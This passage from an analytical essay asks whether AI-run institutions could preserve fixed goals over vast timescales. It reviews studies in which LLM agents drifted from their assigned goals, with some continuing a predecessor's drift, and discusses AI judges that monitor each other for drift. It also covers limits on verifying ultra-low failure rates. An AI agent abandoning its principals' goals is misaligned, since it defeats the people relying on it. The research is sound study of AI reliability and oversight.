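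Agents likely drift because they copy patterns from their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single message of the same length, drift mostly fell, so the length of the record did not explain the drift. When they filled the record with meaningless replies from the agent, some agents kept replying that way. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

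In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a different simulation, where agents decided which hospital patients to treat first, most models recovered well.

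A restarted judge may begin with perfect weights and then read years of records from an AI that has drifted, so the institution would have to control what the judge reads as carefully as it controls the stored weights. Shortening the records would not fully solve this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, warns that compressing an agent's context can silently erase parts of it. The survey also describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which every model sometimes fell into a loop that it rarely escaped. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the agent's context was, so resetting an AI only when its context filled up would not prevent them.

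We cannot estimate from either set of experiments how often mature AI would fail. Even if all 240 of Sonnet's runs were comparable, finding no drift in its purchases would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.2% per run. The trillion-year example needs a rate of 10⁻¹⁴. High rates today do not refute the claim, since developers built these models to be useful assistants, not to preserve a goal over very long periods. The agents also got their goals from written instructions, while a long-lived institution would want goals instilled by training. Drift under the same kind of pressure fell sharply between the 2025 and 2026 studies, so these rates can change quickly. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model they tested.

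### Telling drift from learning

Financial simulations make drift easy to measure because the researchers know which stocks serve the goal. Outside a simulation, a change in behaviour may be drift or a sensible response to new facts. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), telling the two apart "remains an open challenge", and evaluators have no general standard for deciding whether an AI has kept its goal.

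One sign of drift that Finnveden and colleagues propose is that a less-informed copy objects to an accurate summary of the new reasoning. To check for this, the institution could use limited AI systems to search for summaries that would provoke an objection, and let less-informed copies question the more-informed one directly.

Suppose an institution exists to ban weapons of mass destruction, and its judge approves forty nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid. A less-informed copy of the judge is told only that the judge has approved forty nuclear bombs, and it objects. That summary is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the judge had stopped caring about the ban. To find out whether the judge still cares, the copy has to learn about the asteroid, the alternatives and the evidence for both. The more it learns, the better it can assess the decision, but the more it is exposed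 to whatever might have changed the judge's values.

A thorough search for objections would also turn up many false alarms. If one accurate summary in a thousand makes a good decision sound like a betrayal, a search through 10,000 summaries will almost certainly find at least one such summary. Ignoring isolated objections would reduce false alarms but also let some real drift through.

How much change to allow depends on the goal. An institution meant to do what certain people would have wanted may have to let its AI systems reconsider their views as those people would have. Safeguards against drift can also block changes that come from reflection, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that many institutions would want to allow those changes.

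### Avoiding difficult questions

If the judges cannot agree on whether an AI has drifted, the institution can stop pursuing the question. Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is probably not the best but is certainly not catastrophic. The institution could then design weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. More cautious institutions would ban unnecessary philosophy, or also halt technological and social change to prevent new dilemmas.

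Stopping change would greatly reduce the number of new judgements. In the trillion-year example, suppose only novel cases can mislead every judge. If the institution faced one novel case every hundred million years instead of one a year, it would face only 10,000 in a trillion years. If one novel case in a million misled every judge, the total risk would be about 1%. But the institution would have to survive on the technology it already had.

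A reader of the paper doubted that an institution could block every dangerous argument. The reader imagined a civilisation that wants as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would create twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw that most of the civilisation's AI systems share, and the design produces something other than pleasure. Fixing the goal on one design would not solve the problem, because that design might be poor, and a bad argument could still mislead the AI about how to make more of it.

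Finnveden broadly agreed. A civilisation that wanted to keep thinking could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. He guessed that a competent civilisation committed to finding the right answers would probably succeed, at least on questions with well-defined answers, but he was more pessimistic about a civilisation attached to its current views. He said an institution could block dangerous reasoning by being "unreasonably conservative", though this seemed to him like a bad idea. Under this approach, most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy.

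The reader questioned whether an institution could separate technology from philosophy in this way, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. If it banned philosophy, it might also have to give up much of its technology.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that institutions might all end up with much the same values if they keep thinking about philosophy. In that case, only institutions that stagnated by refusing to think about some questions could preserve a wide variety of goals.

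The same reader thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than its technical feasibility. If the only workable method gave up 99% of the future's potential value, few people who cared about that value would choose it. Finnveden and his co-authors did not estimate this loss.

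## What a very small failure probability can be worth

With seven copies of each bit, the calculated chance of losing any of Finnveden's petabyte over a trillion years is about five in a trillion. That figure alone doesn't justify dismissing the risk of data loss, because it comes from a calculation rather than observation, and the calculation could be wrong.

### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

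Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, so its readers must estimate the other terms themselves. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

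The same sum works for a goal file. Suppose the calculated chance of losing it is 10⁻¹², the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a 10% chance of loss. Then

10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The calculated figure is about one hundred-millionth of this total. If the institution added copies until the calculated figure fell to 10⁻²⁴, the total would still be one in 10,000.

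Both added numbers are guesses, though one in a thousand is not especially harsh. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, although physics and mathematics may have fewer of them than medicine. The 10% is harder to judge. In the Google study, wrongly assuming that machines fail independently raised the estimated lifetime of five copies by a factor of nearly four million, so a single bad assumption can make an estimate far too high.

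Ord and colleagues look for flaws separately in an argument's calculations, its model and its underlying theory. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. A standard search routine in Java contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

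The storage argument is unlikely to contain arithmetic mistakes, since the calculations are short and easy to repeat. Its mathematical theory is also secure. The model is more doubtful, because it assumes independent bit flips, prompt repairs and honest correctors for the whole period. The argument could also contain a mistake like Kelvin's, since the hardware depends on physics that people have studied for only a few centuries.

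Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the analysis is flawed, though a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

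The collider's safety case had a flaw. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because no one would be left to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which was lower than the original bound. The conclusion still held, but no one could have known that it would before the flaw was discovered.

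*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The article argues that this figure is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the underlying assumptions are much more uncertain. "Meaningless" is a little too strong for storage, because an institution that calculates a failure probability of 10⁻¹² can stop worrying about independent bit flips and work on something else.

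A flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate when the estimate is moderate, but an estimate of 10⁻¹² leaves almost no room for error in that direction. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed too, but reply that this changes little. Someone who is 90% sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that calculated figures should be taken at face value, should still put the risk to the goal file at about 10⁻⁵, ten million times the calculated risk.

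Some small probabilities can be trusted. Lottery operators rightly rely on odds far below one in a million, because they sell enough tickets to check whether people win about as often as predicted.

Independent arguments can also reduce the doubt. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The black holes should decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If that reasoning also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

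If a goal file had two independent safety arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. With the same 10% chance of loss in that case, the total risk would be about one in ten million. But the second argument could not rest on the same assumptions as the first. Adding an eighth or ninth copy of each bit only improves protection against independent flips, where the first argument was already strong.

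### What a clean record can show

Lottery operators can check their odds, so it is natural to ask whether an institution could check its own. Suppose each trial has a probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore probably below 0.3%. An institution meant to last a trillion years with at most a 1% chance of failure needs a failure rate of no more than 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Confirming that rate would take 3 × 10¹⁴ years without a failure, which is 300 times as long as the institution is meant to last.

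Manufacturers shorten such tests by running many units at once. A million archives would cut the time to 300 million years, but only for failures that strike each archive separately. If a million archives run for ten years without trouble, each archive probably has fewer than three local failures per ten million years. But the test covers only ten years for events that would hit every archive at once, so their rate could still be as high as 30% a year.

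Running more units helps reveal software flaws that depend on unusual inputs, if different units receive different inputs, but not flaws that depend on time. If every archive had a clock that overflowed after 10,000 years, all million archives would pass the ten-year test and then fail on the same day.

Engineers met this problem long before anyone applied it to lock-in. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers with one unit would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

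Fixing bugs as they are found does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs whose failure rates had dropped as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trends to the required failure rate. For one program, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

They allow one exception, for a system that rarely has to do anything, because testers can check it quickly. A program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 16 days of testing. This could work for an AI that makes a few critical judgements a century, if the testers know the right answers and can invent cases like the ones it will face.

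Butler and Finelli also explain why testing can refute independence but never confirm it at these levels. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, two or more should fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures is instead one in ten million hours, a century of testing still has about a 92% chance of showing none. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent, and underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 300.

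Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. For someone who starts with no information about a system's failure rate, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. An archive that has lasted a thousand years without failure has about a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting another trillion years. The owners of a well-designed archive know more about it than its age, so this isn't a sensible forecast for it, but nearly all their confidence that it will last that long has to come from that other knowledge.

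Littlewood and Strigini therefore considered what the other knowledge could be. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system or the world around it. A record of success with similar systems helps only modestly. By their formula, a method that has worked n times out of n has an expected success rate of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone with no other information. An institution that had redesigned its correctors 98 times without a lasting mistake would therefore have a 1% chance of making one in the next redesign. If it redesigned them once a century, it would need that chance to be one in a trillion.

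Very reliable software exists. Bell's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

Later writers have mostly refined these limits. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain a reliability claim is true, and that expert judgement will continue to matter. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Neither paper makes it possible to test for a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹⁴ a year.

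### A petabyte for a century

Even a century of plain storage is out of reach. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, asks for only an even chance that a petabyte will survive 100 years undamaged. If each bit has a half-life H, the probability that B bits all survive for T years is 2 to the power −BT/H. This equals one half when

H = B × T = 8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10¹⁷ years,

or about 60 million times the age of the universe. Keeping the petabyte for a trillion years with a 1% risk of any error would take a half-life of about 5.5 × 10²⁹ years.

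Rosenthal imagines checking the century standard within one year by watching a thousand petabytes. A storage system that barely met the standard would lose a bit in about seven of those petabytes (he says five). The equipment comparing the bits would also have to be more reliable than the storage it was checking. He concludes that preserving bits is "an unsolvable problem" in the sense that nobody could confirm in time that a solution worked.

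These half-lives describe bits in a complete system, including all its repairs, and Finnveden's scheme easily achieves them on paper. An engineer can measure how often single bits flip and calculate the system's loss rate from that. But Rosenthal warns that such models leave out software bugs, intruders and staff mistakes, so he treats a calculated loss rate as the minimum to expect. Over 20 years at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of all data losses.

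Moving data to new equipment every five years does not reduce the reliability needed to preserve it for a century. The same number of bits is at risk for the same number of years, and each move can introduce errors.

### A failure rate that falls

The best reply to all this is that future conditions may differ from those in the test. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per year, given no earlier failure. If it stays at h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). Toby Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk works out to one in a million per year. At that rate, an institution has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a trillion.

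But an institution that gradually became more stable would have a falling hazard rate. Finnveden and colleagues add that whenever it noticed a mistake, it could change its procedures to make similar mistakes less likely.

With a changing hazard rate h(t), the chance of survival is e^(−R), where R is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. Suppose

h(t) = h₀/(1 + t/τ)²,

where h₀ is the starting rate and τ measures how long improvement takes. After τ years, the rate has fallen to a quarter of h₀. Adding it up over T years gives

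R = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt = h₀τ × [1 − 1/(1 + T/τ)].

The expression in brackets is always less than 1, so the total risk never exceeds h₀τ, however long the institution lasts. If h₀ is one in a million per year and τ is 1,000 years, this limit is 0.1%, and half of that risk falls in the first thousand years.

This is a strong reply because it shows that extreme longevity does not require extreme reliability at the start, but it depends on how fast the failure rate falls. The table shows four possible paths for the rate, all with the same h₀ and τ.

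| Hazard rate after t years | Expected failures in a trillion years | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ (constant) | 1,000,000 | practically zero |
| h₀/√(1 + t/τ) | 63 | practically zero |
| h₀/(1 + t/τ) | 0.021 | 98% |
| h₀/(1 + t/τ)² | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Total risk also depends on the starting rate, h₀. A regime that would last about a thousand years without improvement has an h₀ of one in a thousand per year. To keep its total risk to 1% on the fastest path in the table, it would need a τ of about ten years.

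### What would make the rate fall

For independent losses, the institution only has to add copies, so this part of the hazard can fall as fast as anyone likes.

Learning from mistakes seems to work more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, so the failure rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of testing time. An institution that improved at that pace from the starting point in the table would almost certainly fail within a trillion years.

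The slowdown generally happens because the faults that cause the most trouble usually appear first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults appear less often, so fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

Evidence from one command-and-control system cannot establish a limit for advanced AI. AI systems could search for faults before any cause a failure, or rebuild a whole system on safer principles instead of patching it. But they would still have to find the faults, and an institution gets no chance to learn from a failure that destroys it or permanently changes its goal.

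Unknown causes are the harder problem. Suppose the institution deals with every danger it understands, but an unrecognised one remains at a constant rate c. The total over T years is then at most

h₀τ + cT.

If c is one in a trillion a year, the institution has about a 63% chance of failing within a trillion years, because cT reaches 1 by then. To keep this part of the risk to 1%, c must be no more than 10⁻¹⁴ a year, the limit that testing could not confirm.

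Some unknown dangers would decline along with the known ones. An institution that spreads to several stars protects itself against anything that can destroy only one solar system, whether or not anyone foresaw it. General skill at repair and recovery would help with many surprises. But neither would protect against a blind spot that every AI system shares, or a physical event that reaches every copy.

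By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who has seen t₀ years without a failure estimates the hazard rate as 1/t₀. This estimate falls with each further safe year, even if the institution has learned nothing and the true rate has never changed.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with stagnation, one of the 2022 paper's safeguards against drift. An institution that stops learning also stops finding its own faults, so its hazard rate may settle at a constant level. That level could be low enough for millions of years. To last a trillion, the institution would have to reach a very low rate before it stopped learning, or keep learning and accept some risk that this changes its goal.

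A falling rate is also harder to verify than a constant one. Butler and Finelli note that testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of a system's life. On the fastest path in the table, the rate after a trillion years would be about 10⁻²⁴ a year, ten billion times lower than the rate that is already impossible to test.

### What the 2022 probabilities measure

The probability that storage fails can be five in a trillion if the model is right, but no calculation inside the model can give the probability that it is right. Even with reliable storage, a trillion-year stable society may not be possible, because it also needs aligned AI, control of drift and protection from rivals.

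Finnveden and colleagues distinguish how stable an institution is from how confident they are that it could be built. They call an institution very stable if a "hyper-informed observer", someone who has watched millions of similar civilisations, would give it a high probability of lasting. They separately estimate how likely it is that people could build such an institution. Similarly, an engineer might be 60% sure, given what they know, that a bridge follows a design with a one-in-a-million annual risk of collapse.

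Their claim that storage errors would be "extremely unlikely" over billions of years is therefore compatible with their much lower confidence that a trillion-year society is feasible. The reliability of error-correcting codes can't raise that confidence to near certainty, because most of their doubt was about other things.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that such a society is feasible, and a 99% chance that a feasible one would last once built. If an infeasible one would certainly fail, the overall chance of lasting is about 59%. Reducing the calculated storage risk from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴ would not change the first ten decimal places of that figure. Evidence about goal drift that raised the 60% to 70% would increase it by almost ten percentage points.
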